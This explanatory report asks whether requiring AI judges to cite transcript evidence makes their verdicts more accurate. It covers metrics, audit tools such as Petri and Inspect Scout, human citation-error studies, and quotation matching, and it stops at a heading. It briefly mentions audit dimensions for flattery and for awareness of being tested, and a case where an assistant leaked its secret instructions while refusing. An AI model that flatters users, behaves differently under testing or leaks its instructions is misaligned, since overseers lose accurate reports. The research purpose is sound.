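# Does requiring AI evaluators to cite textual evidence make their judgments more accurate?

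## What does it mean for an AI evaluator to cite evidence?

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates a text and returns a verdict. The text may be a student's essay, a chatbot's answer, a factual claim, or the transcript of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task on its own with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model), and some call the judges autograders or scanners. Many people who run judges give them an evidence requirement, an instruction to quote or point to the passages each verdict is based on. This may make the verdicts more accurate or only make them look better supported.

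A judge receives instructions, one or more criteria, and the text to be judged. A criterion is a single stated requirement that the text meets or fails, and a set of criteria is a rubric. Some judges also receive source material, such as the article that a summary should reflect or the intended solution to a programming task. The judge returns a score from 1 to 10, a label such as "supported", or a verdict of "met" or "not met", usually with a few sentences of explanation. It may also abstain with a verdict such as "not enough information".

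Language-model judges replaced much cruder programs. PyRIT, Microsoft's tool for probing AI systems for harmful behaviour, once detected refusals by looking for the word "Sorry" (Song, 2026, *Scoring Scorers*). Its developers later switched to a language model because string matching failed on more complex attacks. By 2026 such judges had much wider uses. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) list assessing models, filtering training data, monitoring deployed systems, and providing rewards in training. A tool from the United Nations University (UNU) scores research papers against criteria that the user writes, and supports the scores with direct quotes.

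AI evaluators matter most when they are used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, an evaluator checks each one against a rubric, and training makes the kinds of answer that score highly more likely. If the evaluator wrongly passes a certain kind of answer, the model learns to produce more of it.

### A refund log

The examples throughout come from one invented case, in which a shop uses an AI agent for customer support and the shop's software keeps a log with one line per event.

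| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1 | The customer reports a cracked kettle and asks for $80 back. |
| 2 | The agent looks up the order and confirms the price. |
| 3 | The agent tells the customer that a limit applies to refunds. |
| 4 | The agent issues a refund of $50. |
| 5 | The agent tells the customer that the refund limit is $50. |
| 6 | The customer complains about the missing $30. |

The criterion is "the agent stated the refund limit before issuing the refund", and stating the limit means giving the amount. The right verdict is "not met", because the agent issued the refund in line 4 and didn't give the amount until line 5. Line 3 mentions a limit but doesn't include the amount.

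### Four forms of the requirement

In the loosest form of the evidence requirement, the evaluator gives its verdict before the quotation: "Answer met or not met. Then quote the line of the log that best supports your answer." A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so a quotation that comes after the verdict cannot change it. The model may, however, have gone through the log in its reasoning before it answered.

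An instruction that puts the quotation before the verdict might be "First copy out every line that bears on the criterion. Then answer met or not met." The copied lines become part of the text from which the model produces its answer, so they can affect that answer. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and several partners, recommends asking for the explanation before the grade, but notes that this helps less with models that already reason before answering.

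A program can check the quotation in either position, as in this instruction: "Copy the line exactly. A program will search the log for your quotation and return your answer for another attempt if it finds no match." The search can confirm that the quoted words occur in the log, but not that they are relevant to the criterion.

The strictest form adds a validation rule, which checks the cited evidence after the judge answers and replaces the verdict if the evidence does not support it. For example: "Quote the lines that show the amount coming before the refund. If they do not show it, the system will record not met, whatever you answer." This rule corrects a mistaken "met", but it also overturns a correct one if the judge chose a poor quotation.

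### Four ways for evidence to fail

The simplest property of a citation is existence, which means that the cited span (the exact text the judge quotes or points to) occurs in the source. Suppose the judge returns "met" and quotes line 3 as "The agent tells the customer that refunds stop at $50," but no line of the log contains those words. A text search would catch this error immediately.

Support is harder to check. A cited span supports a verdict if, read in context, it establishes what the judge cites it for. Suppose the judge now returns "met" and correctly quotes line 3 as proof that the agent stated the limit, but the quoted words contain no amount. Peng and colleagues found this pattern in the mistakes of strong judges. They call it partial satisfaction, meaning that the judge treats fragmentary evidence as if it fulfilled the whole criterion. In a stylized example from their paper,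 based on a real case, a coding assistant had secret instructions, and the criterion was that it should not reveal them. The judge passed the assistant because it had refused to hand over a password-like key, but in refusing, the assistant had told the user what the secret rule was.

Completeness means that the judge has not left out passages that would change the verdict. Suppose the judge returns "met" and cites line 5 to show that the agent stated the limit. Line 5 does show that, but the judge omits line 4, which shows that the refund came first. (If the judge had cited line 5 as proof of the whole criterion, including the order, the fault would be one of support.) Such omissions are easy to make in long transcripts. The coding transcripts that Peng and colleagues collected average 49,400 tokens, or word fragments, and a criterion about tool use may require the judge to inspect every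 relevant tool call in one of them.

The last property is reliance, which means that the verdict depends on the cited span and would change if someone removed or altered it. Suppose the judge returns "not met" and cites lines 4 and 5. The verdict is right, and the evidence is real, relevant and complete. If we then swap the two lines, so that the agent gives the amount before paying, the criterion is met. If the judge still returns "not met" when we run it again, its verdict never depended on the order of the two events. The judge may have relied on the complaint in line 6, which the swap left unchanged. Deleting line 5 would have been a poor test, because "not met" is still correct when the agent never gives the amount.

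Anyone with the log can check existence, support and completeness by reading it, but checking reliance requires running the judge again on an altered text. All four are distinct from accuracy. In the last case, the judge got the right answer without relying on its evidence, and a judge could also return a correct "not met" with a made-up quotation.

### Tools that audit transcripts

Safety researchers have built the evidence requirement into several tools for reading transcripts that are too numerous or too long for people to read. One is Inspect Scout, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built with Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops evaluation software. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes scanners that look for refusals, failed commands, and signs that a model knows it is being tested. Under the default prompt, printed in Meridian Labs'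 *LLM Scanner*, the judge receives a transcript with numbered messages and must write an explanation that includes the numbers of the messages it refers to, then give its answer on the last line. In the worked example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's WiFi and the assistant declines. The judge explains that the refusal is in message 2 and answers "yes", and the software turns the message number into a link. The link points to the whole message, so the reader still has to find the relevant words within it.

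Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, lets users choose whether the judge must cite evidence. Users specify the fields of the judge's output, and according to Transluce's *Rubrics and Judges*, turning on citations for a text field requires the judge to cite specific parts of the transcript. The order of verdict and evidence varies within Docent's documentation. The default output format for its search feature lists the cited explanation before the label, while an example in Transluce's *Analysis Plans* lists the label first.

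Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, produces transcripts as well as judging them. An "auditor" model plays out a scenario with the model under test, and a judge then scores the conversation. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists 38 built-in dimensions, including flattery of the user and awareness of being tested, each scored from 1 to 10 with a justification that cites particular messages. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and has now handed its development to Meridian Labs.

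Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* explains that Petri's judge writes a justification only for dimensions that score above 1. On most dimensions 1 is the clean result, so when the judge overlooks bad behaviour, it gives no justification for the score and a reviewer has no citations to follow. The same page recommends using the message references to check a score that looks wrong, which is a modest claim about the convenience of human review.

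None of the documentation for the three tools compares the judge's accuracy with and without citations. The ablations Anthropic published with Petri 2.0, which removed one component at a time, concerned the realism of the test scenarios. In Petri's earlier manual, *Scorer*, users who write their own dimensions are advised to read a sample of transcripts and compare the scores with their own view, which is sound advice but doesn't measure the effect of citing. Dubois and colleagues come closest to a claim about accuracy. They write that judges sometimes report content that is clearly not in the transcript, and that forcing them to cite the relevant section helps to reduce these false reports. They give no figures for this and acknowledge that much of what the field knows comes from informal experiments and anecdote. Their worked example is a refusal scanner that scored 0.998 on a measure called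 F1, explained below, over 400 samples. Because Scout asks for citations by default, the scanner was never tested without them, so the score doesn't show how much the requirement contributed.

### Measuring whether verdicts are right

Researchers score a verdict as right or wrong by comparing it with a reference label, usually one assigned by human annotators. Suppose a judge applies the refund criterion to 100 logs. Annotators labelled 30 of them "met" and 70 "not met". The judge returns "met" for 32.

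| | Annotators: met | Annotators: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 24 (true positives, TP) | 8 (false positives, FP) |
| Judge: not met | 6 (false negatives, FN) | 62 (true negatives, TN) |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the labels:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + TN + FP + FN} = \frac{24 + 62}{100} = 0.86$$

The figure flatters a lazy judge when one answer is common. A judge that returned "not met" every time would score 0.70 on these logs without reading any of them. Precision and recall look at the "met" verdicts alone. Precision is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of the truly "met" logs that the judge found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

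$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} = \frac{24}{32} = 0.75 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} = \frac{24}{30} = 0.80$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.80}{0.75 + 0.80} \approx 0.77$$

Balanced accuracy, which Meridian Labs' *Workflow* gives as Scout's headline measure, also corrects for lopsided labels. It averages the judge's success rates on the "met" logs (24 of 30) and the "not met" logs (62 of 70). This judge scores 0.84, while the lazy judge scores 0.50.

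Cohen's kappa corrects for luck in a different way. It takes the observed agreement $p_o$ and subtracts the agreement $p_e$ that would arise by chance if judge and annotators kept their overall rates of "met" and "not met" but paired them at random. In the example $p_e = 0.32 \times 0.30 + 0.68 \times 0.70 = 0.572$, and so

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.86 - 0.572}{1 - 0.572} \approx 0.67$$

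A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, which is where the lazy judge ends up.

For scores on a scale, a near miss should cost less than a wild one. Quadratic weighted kappa, a common measure in essay grading, penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance. With $O_{ij}$ for the share of texts that the annotators scored $i$ and the judge scored $j$, and $E_{ij}$ for the share expected by chance,

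$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 \, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 \, E_{ij}}$$

Suppose annotators score four essays 1, 2, 3 and 4, and one judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 3. The judge's average squared error is 0.25, compared with 2 if the same scores were paired at random, so its quadratic weighted kappa is $\kappa_w = 1 - 0.25/2 = 0.875$. Another judge scores the essays 1, 2, 3 and 1. Its average squared error is 2.25, compared with 2.5 for random pairing, so $\kappa_w = 0.10$. Both judges have the same plain accuracy, 75%, because each matched the annotators on three of the four essays.

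### How far the labels can be trusted

All of these measures count agreement with people, which indicates accuracy only to the extent that the people are right. Peng and colleagues had two groups label every item in their benchmark independently. The groups agreed on 90.4% of the items (kappa 0.808), even after the researchers had removed criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify. A further round of checking settled the disagreements. Measured against the settled labels, the human annotators reached a balanced accuracy of 94.5 out of 100 on research reports and 90.5 on coding transcripts. The best of the 18 models tested reached 94.7 and 89.4. On this material, the strongest AI judges were already about as good as a careful annotator, which left little room for an evidence requirement to show a gain.

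Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared AI judges with human annotators on two datasets. On PandaLM, where the judge chooses between paired answers, the best judge had a kappa of 0.753 and humans reached 0.920, which left the judge room to improve. On Judge's Verdict, a set of technical answers, the best judge's kappa of 0.620 already exceeded the humans' 0.562. Once a judge agrees with the labels better than people do, a further rise in agreement is hard to interpret, because the judge may be giving more correct verdicts or imitating the annotators' habits more closely.

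Faulty labels also shrink real differences. Say a fraction $e$ of two-way labels is wrong, the judge's true accuracy is $a$, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. The judge matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

If 5% of labels are wrong and those errors are unrelated to the judge's, a true improvement in accuracy from 0.90 to 0.94 appears as one from 0.86 to 0.896, and a perfect judge scores 0.95. That assumption is generous, because the judge and the annotators may be misled by the same passage, in which case their shared mistake is scored as correct.

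### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that requiring a judge to cite evidence makes its verdicts agree more often with reliable labels, when the judge, texts and criteria stay the same. The likely mechanism, which Dubois and colleagues describe, is that a judge required to produce a passage is less likely to report something that is not there. If so, the gain should be mainly in precision. Recall may not improve, because requiring evidence does little to help a judge notice what it has missed, and it could even fall if the judge withholds a correct "met" because it can't find a neat quotation.

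The rival hypothesis is that citing evidence improves only the appearance of the verdict. The judge reaches the answer it would have reached anyway and attaches a passage to it. It can usually find a suitable one. In the refund log, a judge that has wrongly settled on "met" could quote line 3 or line 5, since both mention a limit, and a hurried reader might accept either. Both hypotheses predict verdicts with plausible quotations, so counting good citations cannot show which is right. To test them, we can compare the same judge's verdicts on the same items with and without the citation requirement.

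## How reliable are people who must cite their evidence?

For forty years, researchers have been checking how well cited sources support the claims in research papers, mostly in medicine. They call it a quotation error when a source does not support the statement it accompanies. The term covers paraphrases as well as direct quotations, but not misspelled names or wrong page numbers. An AI judge makes the equivalent error when the text it cites does not support its judgment.

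### How researchers check citations

A typical study starts with a random sample of references from a few journals. For each reference, the researchers compare the article's statement with the source it cites. In the more careful studies, two people do this independently. They then classify the statement as correct, a minor error or a major error.

An error is major if the source contradicts the statement, does not support it or is unrelated to it. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) gives examples. One team cited a paper for the claim that drinking alcohol raises the risk of oesophageal cancer, but the paper was about treatment and did not discuss causes. Another team wrote that blood lead levels in their human subjects were below those usually associated with kidney failure. They cited a study of lead poisoning in rats, in which kidney problems persisted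 after blood lead levels returned to normal.

Minor errors leave the meaning largely intact. One team reported that a source had found no link between vitamin A in the blood and cancer, although it had reported this only for breast cancer. Another wrote "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

Whether a reference supports a claim is sometimes a matter of judgement. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, give the example of a sentence that says psychiatrists have long debated some question and cites papers from that debate. Strictly, the sentence should cite a source that says the debate is long-standing. Baethge had accepted such references as correct in an earlier study, and the pair concluded that most researchers in the field do the same. The published error rates are therefore based on fairly lenient checks.

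### Errors per reference and errors per statement

Jergas and Baethge pooled 28 studies covering 7,321 references. They estimated the rate of major errors at 11.9%, minor errors at 11.5% and all errors together at 25.4% (95% confidence interval 19.5% to 32.4%). The three figures come from separate calculations, so they don't add up exactly. The total includes indirect references, where a writer cites a review article instead of the original study. Excluding the indirect references that the researchers could separate out lowers the total to 21.5%.

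Most of the studies behind the 25.4% figure divided the number of errors by the number of references. Writers often cite the same reference several times, so the figure is not the share of cited statements that are wrong. Suppose an article has five references and cites one of them three times, another twice and the rest once, which makes eight cited statements. If two of those statements are wrong, dividing by references gives an error rate of 40%, although only 25% of the statements are wrong.

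$$\frac{\text{errors}}{\text{references}} = \frac{2}{5} = 40\% \qquad \frac{\text{errors}}{\text{statements checked}} = \frac{2}{8} = 25\%$$

A reader who picks a cited statement at random has a 25% chance of picking a wrong one. The method that gives 40% would give 120% if six of the eight statements were wrong, so its result isn't a true percentage. The 40% is 1.6 times the 25% because the article cites each reference an average of 1.6 times.

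Mogull recalculated the error rate per cited statement instead of per reference. The 15 studies that met his criteria, mostly of original research articles, had found 804 errors among 3,337 references, or 24.1 per hundred. Most of the studies hadn't recorded how many statements they covered, so he estimated the total from the four that had, which averaged 1.66 statements per reference. That gave 5,535 statements and an error rate of 14.5% (interval 10.5% to 18.6%). This rate may be a little high, because when several statements cited the same reference, some researchers kept only the worst one.

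An AI judge's citation error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per quotation or per verdict. If a judge quotes three lines for every verdict and one line in ten fails to support the verdict, 10% of the quotations are faulty, but up to 30% of the verdicts contain a faulty quotation.

### The current figures

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) provides the current estimate. It updates their earlier review to 46 studies and, unlike that review, uses statements as the denominator.

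| Review | Studies | Major errors | Minor errors | All errors | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge (2015) | 28 | 11.9% | 11.5% | 25.4% | mostly references |
| Mogull (2017) | 15 | 9.4% | 5.1% | 14.5% | statements |
| Baethge and Jergas (2025) | 46 | 8.0% | 7.8% | 16.9% | statements |

By these figures, about one cited statement in six is wrong in some way (interval 14.1% to 20.0%), and about one in twelve has no support in its source. The total fell from 25.4% because the denominator changed. When Baethge and Jergas applied the new denominator to the 28 studies in their earlier review, they got 17.0%, almost exactly the current figure. They also found no trend from 1984 to 2022 (p = 0.85), so the drop does not mean that writers became more careful.

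Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study of the same kind could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. They had to estimate the denominator, the number of statements, in 22 of the 46 studies. Because those studies had an average error rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for the other 24, Baethge and Jergas think their overall figure is more likely too low than too high. A journal's impact factor was only weakly related to its error rate, so prestige is a poor guide to accuracy. In an earlier study, Baethge rated 21% of wrong quotations as highly important to the message of the paper and 74% as moderately important.

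Seven of the studies reported agreement between raters, with an average kappa of 0.73. Agreement may be much worse on minor errors. The one study in the 2015 review that reported kappa separately for them found only 0.26. The rates for major errors are therefore more trustworthy. People who check an AI judge's quotations can expect the same difficulty, because careful readers sometimes disagree about whether a passage supports a verdict.

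### What scholars' errors say about AI judges

The studies of scholars show that requiring citations doesn't ensure good ones. They can't show whether the requirement makes scholars' statements more accurate, because they don't compare scholars with similar writers who didn't have to cite. A statement with a bad citation may still be true, as Baethge and Jergas point out, and an accurately cited study may itself be wrong.

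The 46 studies also reveal little about completeness. None counted the places where a writer should have cited something and didn't. Baethge and Jergas deliberately left out the question of whether writers choose their sources selectively, for instance by preferring familiar or easily obtained papers. A writer who cites five supportive studies accurately and ignores five contrary ones would get a perfect score.

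The cited sources usually existed. In their 2015 review, Jergas and Baethge left out references too garbled to trace, so every error they counted involves a real publication that doesn't support the claim. A program that checked only whether the cited source exists would have missed all of these errors.

The 16.9% figure for scholars doesn't predict how often an AI judge will cite badly, because the two work under very different conditions. Scholars write from notes and memory, often under time pressure, and Baethge and Jergas's first advice to them is to read the paper they cite. Editors and reviewers rarely check citations, and researchers have repeatedly recommended spot checks with no visible effect on the error rate. An AI judge is usually given the whole source, and a program can easily check that every quotation appears in it. But AI systems also make citation errors, at rates that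 depend heavily on the task.

### Workers who had to paste an excerpt

Paid raters resemble AI judges more closely, because they read a text and return one verdict at a time. *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which some raters had to cite evidence and others didn't. The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, and they judged whether web pages were relevant to a search topic. Each topic came with a description of what the searcher wanted. For "dogs for adoption", a page about a rescue organisation would count as relevant and a breeder's page would not.

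In the standard version of the task, workers chose one of four answers, from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In the other version, they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support their answer. The researchers used 700 pages and collected five judgments per page for each version. They took their reference labels from TREC, a series of search-engine evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For the results below, they ignored the copied sentences, so the differences between the two versions don't depend on anyone checking those sentences.

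| | No excerpt | Excerpt required |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker, two labels | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of one worker, three labels | 47% | 64% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined, two labels | 86% | 92% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined, three labels | 75% | 84% |
| Agreement among workers, two labels (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time per page, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

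The two labels are "relevant" and "not relevant", and the three-label version also separates "highly relevant" from "relevant". Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. A single worker who did not have to cite evidence did only modestly better on two labels than the 54% that someone would have scored by calling every page relevant.

The requirement raised accuracy by 15 percentage points for one worker but only 6 for five workers combined. In both cases it cut errors by 43%, from 35% to 20% for one worker and from 14% to 8% for five. If an evidence requirement cut errors by the same proportion for an AI judge that is already right 94% of the time, the judge's accuracy would rise to about 96.6%. To have a good chance of detecting a gain that small, an experimenter would need about a thousand verdicts with the requirement and another thousand without it, if the two sets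 used different items.

The extra time needed was surprisingly small. The figures of 27 and 29 seconds are for workers who had completed at least 20 tasks. Newcomers took much longer on both versions, and their speed improved more slowly when they had to find an excerpt. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, who introduced the method in 2007 to help train text classifiers, found that annotators took about twice as long when they also had to mark supporting phrases in film reviews.

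### Why the excerpts may have helped

McDonnell and colleagues suggest that workers think more carefully when they have to find an excerpt. They also point to incentives. Workers paid a fixed sum per task can earn more by clicking at random, but finding a believable excerpt for a random answer takes about as much effort as doing the job honestly. Excerpts are also easy to check, so cheats have more reason to fear detection. The experiment didn't separate these explanations. AI judges might benefit too if the gain came from making people go back to the text. But if it came mainly from discouraging cheats, we can infer little from it about AI judges, because a language model doesn't earn money by hurrying and can produce a plausible excerpt for a wrong verdict with almost no effort.

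In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) re-examined the experiment for other explanations, including whether the excerpt version had attracted more experienced workers. They tested this on the 43% of the data that had not been lost. The share of experienced workers was similar in both versions. With excerpts, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 74.7% among inexperienced workers and from 63% to 78.5% among experienced ones.

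The study could not rule out an effect of pay. Both versions of the task paid five cents per page, and some workers may have expected the excerpt version to take longer and avoided it or quit partway. If careless workers were more likely to do so, average accuracy would rise even if no individual judged better. That gain would not carry over to AI judges, which can't turn down a task.

The researchers hired anyone who wanted the work and used no test questions to screen out poor performers. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether requiring people to cite evidence improves careless work. It is weaker evidence about strong AI judges, the best of which already match the labels about as well as careful human annotators do.

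### Excerpts that did less

Accuracy was much lower in a larger follow-up. In *Crowd vs. Expert*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) collected 24,955 judgments of 4,991 pages from a later TREC evaluation, using the version with excerpts. The majority vote of five workers matched the reference label on 79.9% of pages, compared with 92% in the first experiment. We can't tell what the excerpts contributed, because there is no matching figure for judgments without them, but workers who must cite evidence can evidently still be wrong about a fifth of the time.

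In a side experiment on 370 pages, the researchers changed only the order of the work. Accuracy was 78.1% when workers finished one topic before starting the next, and 67.3% when they jumped between topics. Everyone pasted excerpts in both conditions. The difference of almost 11 points was larger than the 6 points that excerpts had added to the accuracy of five workers' combined verdict in 2016.

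Some of the apparent mistakes were not the workers' fault. Two of the researchers re-judged 200 pages on which most workers disagreed with the TREC label, without seeing either judgment. They agreed with TREC on only 51.5% of these pages. They attributed 21.5% to plain mistakes by the TREC assessors, 20% to reasonable differences of opinion, and the rest to various other causes. The excerpts helped the researchers work out why workers had answered as they did.

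The researchers also tried to filter out bad judgments by discarding those whose excerpts overlapped little with anyone else's, on the assumption that workers who understood a page would tend to choose similar sentences. This raised the combined accuracy of five workers from 92% to 96% in the first experiment but lowered it from 79.9% to 77.9% in the follow-up, so an unusual excerpt isn't a dependable sign of a wrong answer.

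In another version of the 2016 task, one worker judged the page and pasted an excerpt, then four others reviewed the page, the answer and the excerpt, and confirmed or changed the answer. The combined verdict was right on 96% of pages, four percentage points higher than for five workers who judged independently with excerpts. Since no reviewers saw the first worker's answer without its excerpt, the improvement may be due to the review rather than the excerpt.

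Workers had the most trouble justifying the answer "not relevant", because a single passage can show that a page is relevant but not that the whole page is irrelevant. One worker, judging the homepage of a radio programme, quoted a paragraph about downloading Adobe Flash, which at least hinted at what the page was for. Others typed "N/A". Kutlu and colleagues considered dropping the requirement for this answer, but they worried that workers would then choose it to save effort. Requiring an AI judge to quote evidence only when it answers "met" carries a similar risk of biasing it towards the answer that needs no evidence.

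### When having to justify a judgment helps

Psychologists have studied the broader question of whether people judge better when they expect to justify themselves to someone, which they call accountability. In experiments, accountability has variously reduced people's biases, left them unchanged and made them worse. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and asked which conditions lead to each outcome. Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck that accountability almost always influences decisions, but not always for the better. Its effect depends on who must answer to whom, for what and under which rules. Sometimes people move towards the views of their audience (Beck, 2017).

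*Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress the most accurate information, but it could also lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they had to answer to. Someone who wants to say what others will accept can cite evidence accurately and still choose it badly. An AI judge could do the same if its instructions reveal which verdict the user hopes for.

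Researchers distinguish process accountability, where people must explain how they reached a judgment, from outcome accountability, where they answer only for whether it turned out well. Requiring people to cite evidence is closer to process accountability. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) compared the two in three studies where people made judgments from several pieces of information. Process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability in relatively simple tasks, where people could work out how much each piece of information should count, but not in complex tasks, where the pieces had to be read in combination.

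If AI judges behave similarly, requiring a quotation should help more with a criterion like the one in the refund log, which depends on two identifiable lines, than with an overall score for essay quality. But de Langhe and colleagues compared people who had to explain their judgments with people who were held accountable for the outcomes. The first group's advantage could arise because accountability for outcomes makes judgment worse, even if having to explain a judgment doesn't improve it.

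Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen's *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (2017) compared people who had to justify their judgments with people who did not. The researchers expected justification to hurt in a task that relied on remembering earlier cases and to help in one that required weighing and adding up information. Each participant learned one of these tasks, and those who had to justify their judgments did so on randomly chosen trials. Neither prediction held up. The participants had no passage to search for, so the result doesn't contradict the gain from pasted excerpts, but it does count against the idea that expecting to explain oneself is enough to improve accuracy.

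*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports that forecasters who answered for both their reasoning and their results were more accurate than those who answered for their reasoning alone. Answering for their reasoning did help forecasters share what they knew more effectively, which made observers more accurate. An instruction to cite evidence holds an AI judge accountable only for its reasoning. To hold it accountable for its results too, developers would have to score its verdicts against reliable labels and use the scores to train or select the judge.

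## How are cited passages checked, and how often do they fail?

A program can check in a fraction of a second whether an AI judge's quotation appears in the source, but deciding whether the passage supports the verdict requires reading it. When there are thousands of verdicts, another language model usually does this, and it makes mistakes too.

### Searching for a quotation

The program first divides the source into numbered units, such as the lines of a log or the sections of a medical guideline. The judge names the unit it is quoting, and the program searches there:

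1. It looks for the quotation character by character and accepts it if it finds a match.
2. Otherwise it normalises both texts and searches again. Normalising removes differences that rarely affect meaning, such as capital letters, extra spaces and the shape of quotation marks.
3. If there is still no match, it may tolerate a small mismatch, such as an ellipsis or a limited number of wrong characters.
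4. If that fails too, it rejects the quotation, and the judge has to try again or loses the citation.

Suppose a judge wants to quote line 4 of the refund log, "The agent issues a refund of $50."

| The judge's quotation | First rule that accepts it |
|---|---|
| The agent issues a refund of $50. | Exact match |
| the agent issues a refund of $50 | Match after normalising |
| The agent issued a refund of $50. | One wrong character allowed |
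| The agent issues a refund of $80. | One wrong character allowed |
| The agent gave the customer $50 back. | None |

The third and fourth quotations each differ from the log by one character. The change in the third is harmless, while the change in the fourth falsifies the amount, but a rule that only counts wrong characters treats them alike. A safer rule would allow no mismatch in numbers or in short words such as "not". The last quotation is a fair paraphrase, but the program rejects it because it only compares wording.

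Quotations with ellipses can also pass a check while misrepresenting the source. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested how well language models support medical answers with quotations. Their program accepts an ellipsis if the pieces on either side appear in the cited section in their original order. It ignores pieces shorter than ten characters, as long as at least two longer ones remain. If we treated the whole refund log as one section, this rule would accept "The agent tells the customer that a limit applies to refunds … the refund limit is $50." Both pieces are genuine, but the ellipsis leaves out the refund that came between them. The rule would also accept an invented "not" between two ellipses, because the word is too short to check. Searching one line at a time would prevent the first problem. The models seldom used ellipses, which appeared in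 7.3% of one model's quotations and at most 2.1% for each of the other thirteen.

For weaker models, the measured failure rate can depend heavily on the matching rule. When the program required an exact match with the source, 55.2% of the quotations from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, failed. When it allowed for formatting and ellipses, 31.0% failed. Even the lower figure may overstate how often the model invented a quotation, since the program also rejects genuine quotations that the model attributes to the wrong section.

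### Copying from a position

The judge can instead output a position, such as "4", and the program prints line 4. Citation features in some commercial model interfaces work this way, and Inspect Scout similarly turns message numbers into links. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier system, LongCite, whose models are trained to cite individual sentences by number.

This method rules out misquotation, because the judge never writes the quoted words. It also shows which of several similar passages the judge is citing. Lines 3 and 5 of the refund log both begin "The agent tells the customer", so quoting only those words would not identify the line.

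The drawback of line numbers is that errors are harder to notice. If the judge should cite line 4 but outputs "3", the program copies a real line that has nothing to do with the payment. It can detect only numbers that don't exist, such as line 9 of a six-line log. A garbled quotation usually matches nothing, so the program can detect the error. Asking for both the line number and the line's first few words combines the advantages, since the program can check one against the other.

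Both methods establish only existence, so support needs a separate check.

### Deciding whether a passage supports a claim

Researchers usually consider a claim supported if the cited passage entails it, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. In 2023, Rashkin and colleagues published Attributable to Identified Sources, a framework for judging whether a source supports a statement. The same year, Gao and colleagues published ALCE, a benchmark that automated a similar check with a small entailment model.

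*UNH @ Rag4Reports*, by Tran, McCarthy and colleagues, describes a very simple check. A model reads a cited document and a claim, then returns scores for entailment, contradiction and neither, and the claim counts as supported if entailment scores highest. This method came first among the entries in a 2026 competition to rank report-writing systems. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.56 with the human one (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones). But ranking systems is easier than judging single citations, because many errors cancel out in a system's average. The program also reads only the first document cited for each claim, so it would fail a claim that needs two documents to support it.

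Two measures summarise the results for a whole text. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support the claim they accompany:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims that their citations fully support}}{\text{all claims}}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that help to support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

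Suppose a judge explains its verdict on the refund log with three claims and four citations.

| Claim | Lines cited | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asked for money back. | 1 | Yes |
| The agent gave the amount of the limit after paying. | 4 and 5 | Yes, together |
| The agent apologised for the limit. | 3 | No |

Citation recall is 2/3 (67%), and citation precision is 3/4 (75%). Both depend on how we define support. Neither line 4 nor line 5 establishes the second claim alone, so precision would drop to 1/4 if we required every citation to prove its claim by itself.

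These measures don't measure whether a verdict is right, even though they share their names with the precision and recall of verdicts. Citation recall also doesn't measure completeness. A judge that made only the first claim and cited line 1 for it would score 100% on both measures without mentioning the refund.

According to Tran and colleagues, a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences written by commercial AI search engines, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Those systems are now several generations old.

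### How often models invent quotations

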